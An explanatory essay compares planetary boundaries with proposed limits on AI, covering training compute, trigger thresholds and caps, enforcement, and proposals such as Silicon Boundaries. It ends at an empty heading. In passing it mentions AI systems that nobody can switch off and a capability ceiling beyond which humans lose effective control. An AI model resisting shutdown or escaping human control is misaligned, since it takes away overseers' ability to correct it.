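# Planetary boundaries as a precedent for science-set limits on AI, and whether such limits can hold without sanctions

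## What are planetary boundaries, and what would a limit of that kind mean for AI?

Planetary boundaries are proposed limits on how far human activity can push the processes that keep the Earth's environment stable. The limit for the climate is 350 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. Johan Rockström, the founder of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and 28 co-authors introduced the idea in 2009 in *Planetary Boundaries*. The journal *Nature* ran a shorter version, *A safe operating space for humanity*. Some researchers now want similar boundaries for artificial intelligence (AI).

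The nine processes are climate change, biodiversity loss, interference with the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, ozone depletion, ocean acidification, freshwater use, land conversion, chemical pollution, and the load of fine particles in the atmosphere.

All nine boundaries use the Holocene as their reference state. This is the period of about 10,000 years since the last ice age, in which temperatures, fresh water and chemical cycles stayed within a fairly narrow range. During that time, people took up farming and built complex societies. Rockström and colleagues argue that Holocene conditions should be the benchmark for a desirable planet because today's economies and technologies depend so heavily on them.

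### The vocabulary, with CO2 as the example

A control variable is the measured quantity that a boundary sets a limit on. For climate change, the best-known one is the concentration of CO2 in the air.

As that concentration rises and the planet warms, parts of the Earth system may reach a tipping point, where a small further change sets off a large and often irreversible one. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), an assessment by PBScience, a laboratory at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, gives the example of melting ice. The melt uncovers ocean water, which reflects less sunlight than ice does. The water absorbs more heat, which melts more ice.

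People choose where to set a planetary boundary, but a tipping point is a physical fact, even though nobody knows exactly which concentration of CO2 would tip an ice sheet. Rockström and colleagues define boundaries as "human-determined values" at a safe distance from the danger, and they place each one at the lower end of the range in which the danger might begin.

Crossing the boundary takes the world into the zone of increasing risk, where the chance of serious or lasting change goes up. For CO2, this zone runs from 350 ppm to 450 ppm, the level at which PBScience says high risk begins. The air held about 280 ppm before the industrial revolution and 426 ppm at the latest count, according to Thompson's *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* (2026), so the world is roughly three quarters of the way through the zone. No abrupt change occurred at 350 ppm. Katherine Richardson,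 an Earth system scientist at the University of Copenhagen who co-wrote the 2009 paper, compares a crossed boundary to high blood pressure, which raises the odds of a heart attack but does not guarantee one.

The safe operating space is the range of conditions in which no boundary is crossed. Crossing even one matters because Rockström and colleagues set each boundary on the assumption that the others had not been crossed. The latest yearly assessment, the Planetary Health Check (2026), finds seven of the nine crossed. Inside the space, people may live and grow rich however they like. The framework contains no plan for how to do so, and the 2009 paper explicitly declines to offer a "roadmap for sustainable development".

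It also contains no law. The 350 ppm figure applies to the whole atmosphere, and dividing a global limit into shares for countries or companies is a separate task, called allocation. CO2 passed 350 ppm in 1987, 22 years before anyone proposed the climate boundary, and stood at 387 ppm when the *Nature* article came out. In practice, the boundary has therefore always been a measure of overshoot. A planetary boundary for AI could likewise fall below the amount of AI already in use.

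### Training a model, running it, and counting the work

Most current AI systems are built on a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions or trillions of them. Training finds good values for these parameters. The computer has the model predict text, compares the prediction with the real text, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. For the largest models, this takes several months of continuous work on hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

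Running a trained model is called inference. A user types a question, and the computer applies the model's parameters to it to produce an answer. A single answer takes very little computation compared with training, but the total grows with every question.

Both activities use compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. Calculation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating point operations. Each is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to make a model. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international review of the evidence, reports that in 2025 the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people alive did one sum per second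 nonstop, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). If a limit were set at ten times the compute of the largest training run to date, developers would reach it in around 20 months at that pace.

The same paper divides an AI company's compute among three uses: serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. A limit on the company's total compute would constrain all three, including safety research. Running a model can also be part of building a stronger one, because companies can now use their own models to do AI research.

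### What exactly would the limit restrict?

"A limit on AI" could restrict the compute used to train a single model, the capability of a single model, or how much AI is in use across society (deployment scale). People switch between these meanings in conversation, but a rule that restricts one may not restrict the others.

Training compute is the easiest to picture because it is a single number that a company can estimate before training starts. Capability is what the finished model can do, such as find and exploit flaws in a bank's software. Testers have to determine this through evaluations, which are systematic tests of a model's abilities and weaknesses.

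More training compute has generally made models more capable, so lawmakers use it as a stand-in for capability. But capability can also rise without more training compute. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute than before. Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, so that it works longer on hard problems and solves more of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this inference-time scaling. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists inference-time scaling among four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a limit on training compute. The other three are fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, and expanding a model that has already been trained.

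Deployment scale differs from training compute and capability because it is not a property of any one model. Suppose that a country's schools, banks and courts all come to rely on the same mid-sized chatbot. Its training compute is the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, and its capability is nearly the same, so neither measure would reflect the country's reliance on it. Conversely, a very capable model used by a dozen engineers adds almost nothing to deployment scale, but it might still be able to help with a serious cyberattack.

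Of these quantities, deployment scale most resembles a planetary boundary. The concentration of CO2 reflects accumulated emissions from every source on Earth, minus what land and sea absorb. A rule about one model's training compute is closer to an emissions standard for a single power station. Every station can meet the standard while total emissions keep rising, because people keep building stations. Similarly, ten thousand models could each stay below a training limit and together take over a large part of the work in an economy.

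Existing rules mostly concern single models. *Beyond Training* finds that every compute threshold it examined attaches duties to training but not to inference. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) surveyed more than thirty governance frameworks, from binding laws to company policies, and found none with an enforceable numerical threshold for the stability of society and the economy as a whole. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* project does address the total amount of AI a society can productively absorb, but its makers are still working out usable thresholds.

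### Trigger thresholds and caps

A trigger threshold is a value above which extra duties apply while the activity stays legal. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places further obligations on its developer, who may still train and sell the model. A United States executive order, since revoked, required reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP.

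A cap is a value that nobody may exceed. A boat that has filled its fishing quota, for example, has to stop fishing. If the European figure were a cap, training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would be illegal. Instead, it is a threshold like the start of a higher income tax band, which people are free to cross but which brings a larger bill. News reports tend to call both caps and thresholds "limits", which makes AI law sound much stricter than it is.

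The word "threshold" can also cause confusion. In the 2009 papers, it means a point at which a natural system changes course, as distinct from the boundary that people set before that point. The glossary in the 2025 Planetary Health Check, however, describes the boundaries themselves as "thresholds". In AI law, a threshold is a limit written into a rule. When a model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP, there are legal consequences, but nothing else need change. Here, "tipping point" means the natural kind of threshold and "trigger threshold" means the legal kind.

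A planetary boundary is worded like a cap but has no legal force, so it does not fit neatly under either legal heading. The *Nature* article proposes that CO2 "should not exceed" 350 ppm, but crossing that boundary does not trigger even a duty to report. A planetary boundary for AI could thus be scientific advice, a trigger threshold that a legislature later builds on that advice, or a cap, and each would require very different things of a company that wants to grow.

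### Sanctions and enforcement

A sanction is a penalty that an outside party imposes on someone who breaks a rule. Fines such as speeding tickets are sanctions, and so are trade restrictions on a country that breaches a treaty. Enforcement is broader and includes anything that puts the rule-breaker at a disadvantage or makes breaking the rule impossible. A speed bump, for example, enforces a speed limit without a sanction, because driving over it too fast can damage the car.

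In AI, a chip supplier that refused to sell to a company outside an agreement would make it harder for that company to stay outside, even if no court or treaty body took part. Weaker arrangements count too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published policies that tie precautions to tests for dangerous capabilities, and *The Human Utility Factor* describes internal review boards as the only means of enforcing them. Such a board may stop a release, but it is part of the company it has to restrain.

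Verification means that others check whether a party is keeping to a limit. It is separate from punishment, since inspectors can uncover a breach without having the power to punish it. But punishment is hardly possible without verification, because someone has to notice the breach first.

The distinction changes what "a limit without sanctions" means. *How defining planetary boundaries can transform our approach to growth*, a popular article that draws on the two 2009 papers, describes steps to "establish and enforce" the boundaries, although no global authority can fine a country for its share of the CO2 in the air. The boundaries could still be enforced if enforcement can take forms other than penalties from such an authority, but it remains unclear what those forms are and how strong they are.

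### Why the comparison attracts people

Climate change and advanced AI both involve risks that cross borders. CO2 emitted in one country warms the whole planet, and an AI model that a company releases in one country can do damage in others.

In both cases, people also worry about points of no return that they cannot locate in advance. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group says that too much AI, or the wrong uses of it, could push a society into abrupt and sometimes irreversible change, although it adds that thresholds for AI, unlike physical ones, shift with context. Part of the worry is feedback, since melting ice leads to more melting and AI that does AI research may lead to faster progress in AI. Some people who fear the AI feedback loop favour pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

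No world government exists to impose limits on either environmental damage or AI. Rival states seem able to accept a number set by scientists without first agreeing on who is in charge. Such a limit also appeals to people who dislike detailed regulation, because it would set an outer boundary without regulating what happens within it.

The usefulness of the comparison depends on whether science can set a limit on how much AI a society deploys, as people often say it has done for the planet. It also depends on whether such a limit would hold if no global body could punish those who crossed it.

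Whether science supports a limit and whether people keep to it are separate questions. The climate boundary rests on decades of research, yet atmospheric carbon dioxide is 76 ppm above it. Most countries drive on the right, though no scientist could show that the right is better than the left. Drivers keep to that rule mostly because of oncoming traffic rather than the police.

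## How is a planetary boundary set, and how much of the number is science?

Scientists set a planetary boundary in five steps. They choose a process that helps keep the Earth stable, choose a control variable to measure it, and take Holocene conditions as the baseline. They then estimate the zone of increasing risk and place the boundary at its safer end. The middle steps rely most on measurement, while the first and last involve a good deal of judgement.

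### The five steps

Rockström and his co-authors picked the nine processes in 2009, and other scientists might have picked differently. In a 2015 update of the framework, also titled *Planetary boundaries*, Steffen, Richardson and colleagues call the nine fundamental but accept that there are many other ways to describe the Earth system's workings. They treat climate change and biosphere integrity (roughly, the variety and functioning of living things) as "core" boundaries because either could push the planet into a new state on its own.

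A control variable should capture the main human influence on the process, and scientists should be able to measure it and use it in computer models. Some simplification is unavoidable. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) uses the area of forest to represent all changes to land, because forests had the strongest link to the climate of any land ecosystem during the Holocene. Ploughing up natural grassland therefore doesn't change the land variable.

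Good data support the baseline. From about 9,000 years ago until the industrial revolution, the Earth's average surface temperature stayed within half a degree Celsius of its mean, according to Richardson and colleagues. Plant growth on land was also steady, at around 56 billion tonnes of carbon a year, give or take about one billion. But these data show only that the Holocene was stable. The case for staying near Holocene conditions rests on how heavily today's societies depend on them.

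The zone of increasing risk, which the 2015 paper calls the "zone of uncertainty", comes next. At its safer end, current knowledge suggests a "very low probability" of crossing a critical threshold or seriously weakening the planet's ability to absorb shocks, and at the other end the probability is much higher. The paper gives no percentage for "very low". The method for estimating the two ends depends on the data for each process, so the nine boundaries are much less uniform than the usual circular diagram makes them look.

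Placing the boundary at the safer end applies the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger is a reason to keep away from it. The margin allows for errors in the estimate and leaves time to react, since a society that notices trouble at the edge of a tipping point may be unable to stop before crossing it.

### CO2: from 450, give or take 100, to 350

Climate change has two control variables, the concentration of CO2 and radiative forcing. Radiative forcing is the change people have made to the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. It covers other greenhouse gases and airborne particles as well as CO2.

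The baseline for CO2 is the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm. The 2009 *Nature* article based the zone of increasing risk on evidence from tens of millions of years ago. The Earth was largely free of ice until CO2 fell below about 450 ppm, give or take 100 ppm. If the great ice sheets formed somewhere between 550 and 350 ppm as CO2 fell, they might be in danger in the same range as it rises. The article set the boundary at the bottom of that range, 350 ppm.

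That figure combines a measurement with a decision to subtract the whole margin of error. If the boundary were set at the central estimate from the same evidence, 450 ppm, today's CO2 level of 426 ppm would be 24 ppm inside the safe operating space. CO2 rose by 3 ppm between the 2025 and 2026 Health Checks, and at that rate it would reach 450 ppm in about eight years.

The boundary, which is 70 ppm above the pre-industrial level, could also have been stricter. Richardson and colleagues explain that most boundaries lie outside the Holocene range because the Earth system can absorb some disturbance.

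Steffen and colleagues later lowered the upper end of the zone from 550 to 450 ppm and left the lower end at 350 ppm. They pointed to changes that had already appeared at just under 400 ppm, including more intense heat waves and faster loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. Richardson and colleagues kept the range of 350 to 450 ppm, which they equate with roughly 1 to 2°C of warming.

Radiative forcing gives a worse reading than CO2, which is still in the zone of increasing risk. The boundary for forcing is 1 watt per square metre above the pre-industrial level, and high risk begins at 1.5. Globaïa's *7 of 9 Planetary Boundaries are breached* (2026), an interactive companion to the latest Health Check, puts the current value at 3.1, more than twice the high-risk threshold. People who say the climate is in the high-risk zone are relying on forcing, even when they quote the CO2 number.

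### Ozone: a boundary that the world is within

Ozone high in the atmosphere protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The control variable is the amount of ozone overhead, measured in Dobson units (DU). At sea-level pressure, 100 DU of pure ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick, and the whole ozone layer would be just under three millimetres thick.

The ozone boundary is a minimum, since less ozone is worse. Steffen and colleagues start from a pre-industrial level of 290 Dobson units (DU) and allow a loss of less than 5%, which puts the boundary at about 275 DU. High risk begins at a loss of 10%. The 2025 PBScience report puts the boundary at 277 DU and the start of high risk at 263 DU. Globaïa's reading for 2026 is 286 DU, safely above the boundary.

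The ozone boundary allows a 5% loss, a round number that matches no known tipping point. If the limit were a 1% loss, the ozone layer would be outside its boundary today. Similarly, CO2 has crossed its boundary but would still be within it if the limit had been laxer.

The global average also leaves out the ozone hole. Steffen and colleagues report that ozone fell to about 200 DU in the Antarctic spring, far below the boundary, while the rest of the world stayed within it. Concentrations of the chemicals responsible have been falling slowly since about 2000, after countries banned them under the Montreal Protocol, but Steinbrecht (2026) does not expect a full recovery for another few decades. Fertilisers and animal waste also release nitrous oxide, which the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Stratospheric ozone depletion* names as the main human-made gas still destroying ozone.

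### The 2026 assessment

More than 60 scientists contributed to the 2026 Planetary Health Check. All seven crossed boundaries are exceeded by more than ever before, according to the Potsdam Institute's press release, *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026). Only ozone and the global load of aerosols (airborne particles) have improved over the past decade.

*Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that four of the seven are in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, and novel entities, the framework's term for synthetic chemicals and other human-introduced substances. Land conversion, freshwater and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Sangomla adds that the recovery of the ozone layer has slowed. PIK warns that global progress on aerosols can obscure regions, such as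 South Asia, where the air is still outside the safe range.

The count "seven of nine" does not show how far each boundary has been crossed. Farming and industry fix about 165 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, against a boundary of 62 million. Ocean acidification is much closer to its boundary. Its control variable describes how easily sea creatures can build shells from a mineral called aragonite, and the boundary is 80% of the pre-industrial value. When PBScience declared it crossed in 2025, the reading was 2.84, just below the boundary of 2.86. If scientists had estimated the pre-industrial value 1% lower, the count that year would have been six.

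### How the numbers have changed

The freshwater boundary used to limit how much water people consume from rivers, lakes and groundwater. In 2015 it stood at 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, and the world used about 2,600. Richardson and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the share of land where people have pushed river flows or soil moisture outside their normal range. By that measure, the world had crossed the boundary long before. The assessment changed because scientists had concluded that the amount of water people use was a poor guide to their effect on the water cycle.

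Several other boundaries also look quite different in the 2025 Health Check from how they looked ten years earlier:

| Process | Steffen and colleagues, 2015 | PBScience, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Freshwater | At most 4,000 km³ consumed a year; reading about 2,600; within | At most 12.9% of land with disturbed river flow and 12.4% with disturbed soil moisture; readings 22.6% and 22%; crossed |
| Functioning of the biosphere | Wild populations at 90% or more of pre-industrial abundance; reading of 84% for southern Africa only | People take at most 10% of pre-industrial plant growth; reading 30%; crossed |
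| Aerosols | Regional boundary for South Asia only | Difference between the hemispheres of at most 0.10 in how much light aerosols block; reading 0.063; within |
| Novel entities | No control variable and no boundary | No synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing; crossed |

The new variable for the biosphere changed the estimate of when people crossed the boundary. Richardson and colleagues calculate that people passed the 10% mark in the late 19th century, though they call the 10% value provisional.

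The measurements can change as well as the boundaries. Globaïa puts the remaining forest at 64% of its original area in 2026, up from 59% in the 2025 report. PIK says the pressure on land is worse than ever, so the difference presumably comes from new data or methods rather than forest regrowth.

Novel entities have been the hardest boundary to set. By 2015 there were more than 100,000 substances in global commerce, and Steffen and colleagues could not find a single quantity to represent them. Linn Persson and colleagues argued in 2022 that the boundary had been crossed anyway, because companies were introducing chemicals faster than anyone could assess them. Richardson and colleagues then used this argument to set the boundary at zero, reasoning that no amount of such substances is truly safe.

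Jahnke, Bai and colleagues reject the zero limit in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (2026). They call it "unattainable and undesirable", since people depend on many of these substances, and object that it is inconsistent with the other boundaries, which all tolerate some risk. (The same logic would set the CO2 boundary at 280 ppm, the pre-industrial level.) Two of the paper's authors, Boris Sakschewski and Levke Caesar, led the 2025 Health Check, so the criticism comes from inside the project. The paper proposes replacing the single figure with indicators of how much of these substances industry produces, how much builds up in places such as the polar regions, and how toxic the resulting mixtures are to living cells. Until there are agreed values for these indicators, one of the seven crossed boundaries rests on a limit that leading scientists in the project consider unworkable.

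Even so, the revisions are not arbitrary, and some of the numbers have held up when checked. Steffen and colleagues derived their limits for nitrogen and phosphorus separately, then compared them using the ratio in which crops take up the two nutrients, about 11.8 to 1. The phosphorus limit of 6.2 million tonnes a year implied a nitrogen limit of 73 million, reasonably close to their separate figure of 62 million.

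### Processes without a tipping point

A common objection is that many of the boundaries do not mark a tipping point. Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, argued in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012) that six of the nine processes have no global tipping point. The six are land use, biodiversity loss, nitrogen, freshwater, aerosols and chemical pollution. They wrote that the damage from these is mostly local or regional, so any global limit is arbitrary and may be a poor guide for people managing a particular river or forest.

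In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm called the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity vague and warned that it encourages harmful policies. A government that believes extinctions are safe up to some level may feel free to allow that many.

Rockström, Richardson, Steffen and Georgina Mace correctly answered in the same journal that their critics had confused boundaries with tipping points. Three years earlier, Steffen and colleagues had written that a boundary "is not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point" and that some of the processes have no global threshold. They kept boundaries for those processes because damage to them can still affect processes that do have tipping points. For example, when forests and soils absorb less carbon, more of it stays in the air, and the added warming melts the Greenland ice sheet.

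Montoya and his co-authors were unconvinced, and asked why anyone would call something a planetary boundary if it was neither planetary nor clearly defined. The reply does have a weakness, because without a tipping point it is much harder to explain why a boundary should not be half or double its value. Where scientists can estimate a tipping point, the boundary leaves a safety margin, and people can argue about how wide it should be. For the South Asian monsoon, the boundary is based on a measure of how much light the aerosols over the region block. The natural background is about 0.15, the rains would probably weaken substantially at around 0.50, and the regional boundary is 0.25.

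Steffen and colleagues set the extinction boundary at ten extinctions per million species each year. They start from a natural rate of about one and, in their words, "add a large uncertainty bound". They admit that they do not know what level or type of loss might set off irreversible change. The current rate is at least 100, so it would exceed even a boundary several times higher. This is strong evidence of a serious problem, but it does little to show that ten is the right boundary.

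The complaint about local conditions also has some force, and Steffen and colleagues largely accept it. They note that a few farming regions cause most of the excess phosphorus. Moving fertiliser from those regions to places with poor soil could both raise the world's harvest and reduce the damage, which a single global total would not show.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even if scientists knew exactly how the risk of losing the ice sheets grows with each extra ppm of CO2, someone would still have to decide how much risk to allow. Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim argue in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (2020) that this decision is a value judgement and therefore political, even when scientists make it in a technical paper.

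The 2009 *Nature* article concedes most of this. It says that choosing a safe distance involves normative judgements about how societies deal with risk, and describes its own approach as conservative. Who should make those judgements is still disputed. The 2015 update had 18 authors, all with posts in Europe, North America or Australia, and only four also had one in Africa or India. This might well affect how they weigh a small chance of catastrophe against, say, cheap fertiliser for a country that has trouble feeding itself, though there is no reason to think it biased their reading of ice cores.

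A boundary that everyone accepted as safe could still be unjust. An ice sheet may remain stable at a temperature that is already killing farm workers. The original framework deliberately leaves out equity, which the 2015 paper treats as a matter for political decisions.

In *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, Rockström, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tried to include justice in setting the limits. They estimate one limit that would keep the Earth system stable and another that would protect people from significant harm, then adopt the stricter of the two. For the climate, the safe limit is 1.5°C of warming and the just limit is 1°C. They estimate that at 1.5°C more than 200 million people, disproportionately the poor, could be exposed to unprecedented average temperatures. Even at 1°C, tens of millions are exposed to dangerous combinations of heat and humidity. They acknowledge that avoiding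 such harm is only part of justice.

The disagreement over 1.5°C suggests that science does not produce a single safe limit. Richardson and colleagues, again including Rockström, equated the 350 ppm boundary with about 1°C and wrote that 1.5°C carries a substantial risk of irreversible change. Their paper came out three and a half months after the one that called 1.5°C safe. The evidence can hardly have changed enough in that time to explain the difference, so the two groups probably drew the line at different levels of risk.

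### What "fixed" and "set by science" can mean

The CO2 boundary has stayed at 350 ppm since 2009, while the concentration in the air has risen much further above it. Nobody has raised the boundary to make it easier to meet, as negotiators often do with a target they are about to miss. A boundary can stay fixed because it describes risk, which does not fall when people fail to reduce emissions.

Scientists can revise a planetary boundary's value, as they did with the top of the CO2 zone, or discard its control variable, as they did for freshwater. A law that copied the 2015 freshwater limit would now limit the wrong quantity. Anyone who bases a rule on a boundary needs a way to update the rule, and a way to ensure that updates follow the evidence rather than the interests of whoever is over the limit.

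The CO2 boundary is "set by science" in the sense that keeping the risk of leaving Holocene-like conditions very low requires keeping CO2 below about 350 ppm. Research supports that link, but it cannot show that "very low" is the right amount of risk to accept. Someone willing to tolerate more risk could choose 450 ppm from the same evidence without making a scientific mistake. The Planetary Health Check website calls the boundaries "scientifically defined guardrails", which is fair for the CO2 zone but overstates how far science determines the exact place of the line within it. The description is even less accurate for the extinction rate, where scientists know that the danger grows but not where it becomes unacceptable, and for novel entities, where the boundary of zero came from a strict reading of the word "safe".

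## Who has drawn boundaries of this kind for AI?

Several groups have proposed boundaries for AI. Some want to keep AI's use of energy, water and materials within the nine existing planetary boundaries, while others want new boundaries for how much AI a society can absorb before jobs, institutions or social ties begin to give way. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both use the idea of a safe operating space, but a limit of one kind may not prevent the harms that the other is meant to prevent. A data centre that runs on solar power adds little to global warming, but its chatbots can still replace thousands of call-centre workers.

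A boundary needs a control variable, a numerical limit, and a way to keep people within it if it is to restrain anyone. Most proposals so far have no numerical limit. One paper offers all three, but its calculations are wrong.

### Keeping AI within the existing nine

In 2025 Gaffney, Luers and nine co-authors proposed an "Earth alignment principle" in the journal *Nature Sustainability*. AI researchers use "alignment" for the task of making AI systems act as people intend, and the principle extends the idea to the planet. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* lists the principle's three criteria. AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not hinder it. Access to AI tools should be fair and should not concentrate power. AI should also support social cohesion, trust and reliable information.

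The co-authors want governments and the UN to classify AI systems that clearly threaten the Earth's stability as "high" or "unacceptable" risk. They also want companies to report how their AI affects the environment and society. But they give no figure for how much CO2 or water AI may account for. To derive one from the nine planetary boundaries, somebody would first have to allocate AI a share of them. Because the climate boundary has already been crossed, a strict reading would leave AI no share.

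Much of the environmental damage may also happen outside data centres. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) concentrates on harm from building AI into farming, industry and infrastructure. Driverless cars are one example. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites research in which automation cut a car's operating emissions by 21% on average. Other estimates suggest that easier travel would lead households to drive between 2% and 47% more, and this extra traffic would not appear on an AI company's electricity bill. Over their whole life cycle, autonomous electric cars may emit about 8% more greenhouse gases than electric cars with a driver.

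Writing for the German Informatics Society, Schön and colleagues want developers to assess such effects before they release a model, deploy it on a large scale or build major infrastructure. The assessment would weigh social benefits against environmental costs, so it could in principle stop a project. They also call for independent checks on companies' figures, wider public participation, and a global framework that aligns AI with planetary boundaries. They do not say how much harm would be too much, and their evidence would hardly support a figure. It consists of a literature review, whose sources one author selected, and six interviews that they describe as illustrations. Pérez-Ortiz likewise wants designers to treat ecological limits as "first-class design constraints" but does not give numerical values for the limits.

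*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests capping data centres' energy use or setting "compute budgets" because of the rebound effect. When something becomes more efficient, people often use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Recent figures in the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* fit this pattern: the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. An energy cap would at least have a control variable that meters already record, though O'Neill and colleagues do not say what the limit should be.

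### Is AI's heat a tenth planetary boundary?

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose AI's waste heat as a tenth planetary boundary and warn that the world will cross it in less than 6.5 years. Their starting point is sound, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat.

They begin with the 0.3°C of warming that they say remains before 1.5°C. They multiply this by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree, which they put at 4.76 × 10²³ joules, and get a limit of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it gives off, or about 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Dividing the limit by that amount gives 6.5 years.

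This calculation does not include AI's growth. It assumes the Earth's energy imbalance stays at today's level, and Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that greenhouse gases cause most of that imbalance. The countdown ends at 1.5°C of warming, which they treat as the start of ecological collapse, although scientists disagree about how risky that much warming would be.

In a second scenario, runaway AI growth shortens the countdown to four or five years, but the paper gives no growth rate. Data centres would have to use about seven times as much electricity each year as the year before for AI's heat to shorten the countdown to five years. Their consumption grew by 17% in 2025, according to the IEA.

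Data centres produce very little heat on a planetary scale. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the IEA's latest projection that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by the end of the decade, double the current level. That averages 114 gigawatts, or 0.0002 watts per square metre across the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, which is about 1/4,500 of the climate boundary of 1 watt per square metre. AI's share is smaller still, because the projection covers every kind of data centre and includes solar and wind power, which *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats as adding no heat to the planet.

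The IEA's figures imply that the world's final energy consumption is around 430 exajoules a year, about 2% of the heat that the Earth gains. Yet the equation in Part II attributes all of that gain to human waste heat.

The CO2 from generating the electricity does more damage than the direct heat, mainly because it lasts. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes today. The 70% rise that Kitson reports would bring them to roughly 300 million tonnes in 2030. If half of that stays in the air, one year's emissions raise the CO2 concentration by about 0.02 ppm, which traps about 0.0002 watts per square metre, almost exactly the same as the direct heat.

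The direct heat escapes to space soon after the machines stop. Much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries, and each year's emissions add to it. After ten years at the 2030 rate, the accumulated CO2 would trap about ten times as much heat as the data centres give off. This trapped heat would be only about 0.2% of the climate boundary. Data centres therefore belong under the existing climate boundary with every other user of electricity, and a separate boundary for their heat would add nothing.

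The proposal also includes no way of keeping to the limit. Zhu and Zhu want the industry to use AI to cut heat and emissions from other human activities, and in an earlier paper they reject halting AI's growth with an "unequivocal no".

### Silicon Boundaries

If AI's footprint fits within the climate boundary, any case for limiting the scale of deployment has to rest largely on AI's effects on society. The most developed attempt to set boundaries for these effects is the Silicon Boundaries project, led by Ben Caldecott of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Jakob Thomä of Theia Finance Labs. They developed the idea in September 2025 and launched the project in March 2026 with a report, *Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability*.

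A Silicon Boundary is the point at which the contribution of AI and related technologies to social instability outweighs their benefits. The related technologies include social media, robotics and quantum computing, so the project covers a good deal more than AI. Thomä and Caldecott sort the boundaries into nine categories:

| Category | Examples of the harms |
|---|---|
| Information integrity and shared reality | Disinformation; AI agents that pose as people |
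| Social cohesion and connectedness | Loneliness; polarisation |
| Political stability | Automated propaganda; targeted manipulation |
| Economic participation and distributional stability | Job losses; concentration of markets in a few firms |
| Physical and mental health | Compulsive use; errors in diagnosis |
| Safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence | Cyberattacks; autonomous weapons |
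| Financial stability and capital misallocation | Too much investment in computing; trading algorithms that all move together |
| Rights, consent and human dignity | Mass surveillance; AI systems that nobody can switch off |
| Environmental sustainability | Energy and water use; electronic waste |

The last category includes AI's environmental footprint, so the project combines the two ideas. Not every boundary concerns scale. Loneliness might well grow with the number of people who talk to chatbots instead of friends, but a single AI system that nobody can switch off could be dangerous by itself. A limit on that kind of danger would have to apply to individual systems, as the "SAFE AI Operating Point" does. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this proposed ceiling on capability and autonomy as the point beyond which humans cannot keep effective control.

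The March report counted "over thirty" individual boundaries. The project's website now lists 45, but none has a numerical threshold yet. One of the report's diagrams puts 1.5°C beside global warming and question marks beside the silicon equivalents, which are screen time, the spread of digital services, and computing power. These would make very different control variables. For example, someone who hands the weekly shopping to an AI agent reduces their screen time but uses more computing power.

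The definition of a boundary needs to be more precise before anyone can attach a number to it. In *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), the statement that launched the project, Caldecott describes a boundary first as the point where AI "begins to erode" something society needs, such as trust, and then as the point where costs start to exceed benefits. The first point could come much earlier, because a technology might begin to weaken trust while it still does far more good than harm. Whoever sets the threshold will have to choose between the two, and only the earlier one resembles a planetary boundary, which includes a margin of safety.

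The project also treats too little AI as a problem. Its website describes a safe operating space with a lower limit as well as an upper one, and says that a society below the lower limit forgoes benefits and leaves expensive data centres idle. No planetary boundary has both. The climate boundary, for example, sets no minimum for CO2.

### How the two kinds of boundary differ

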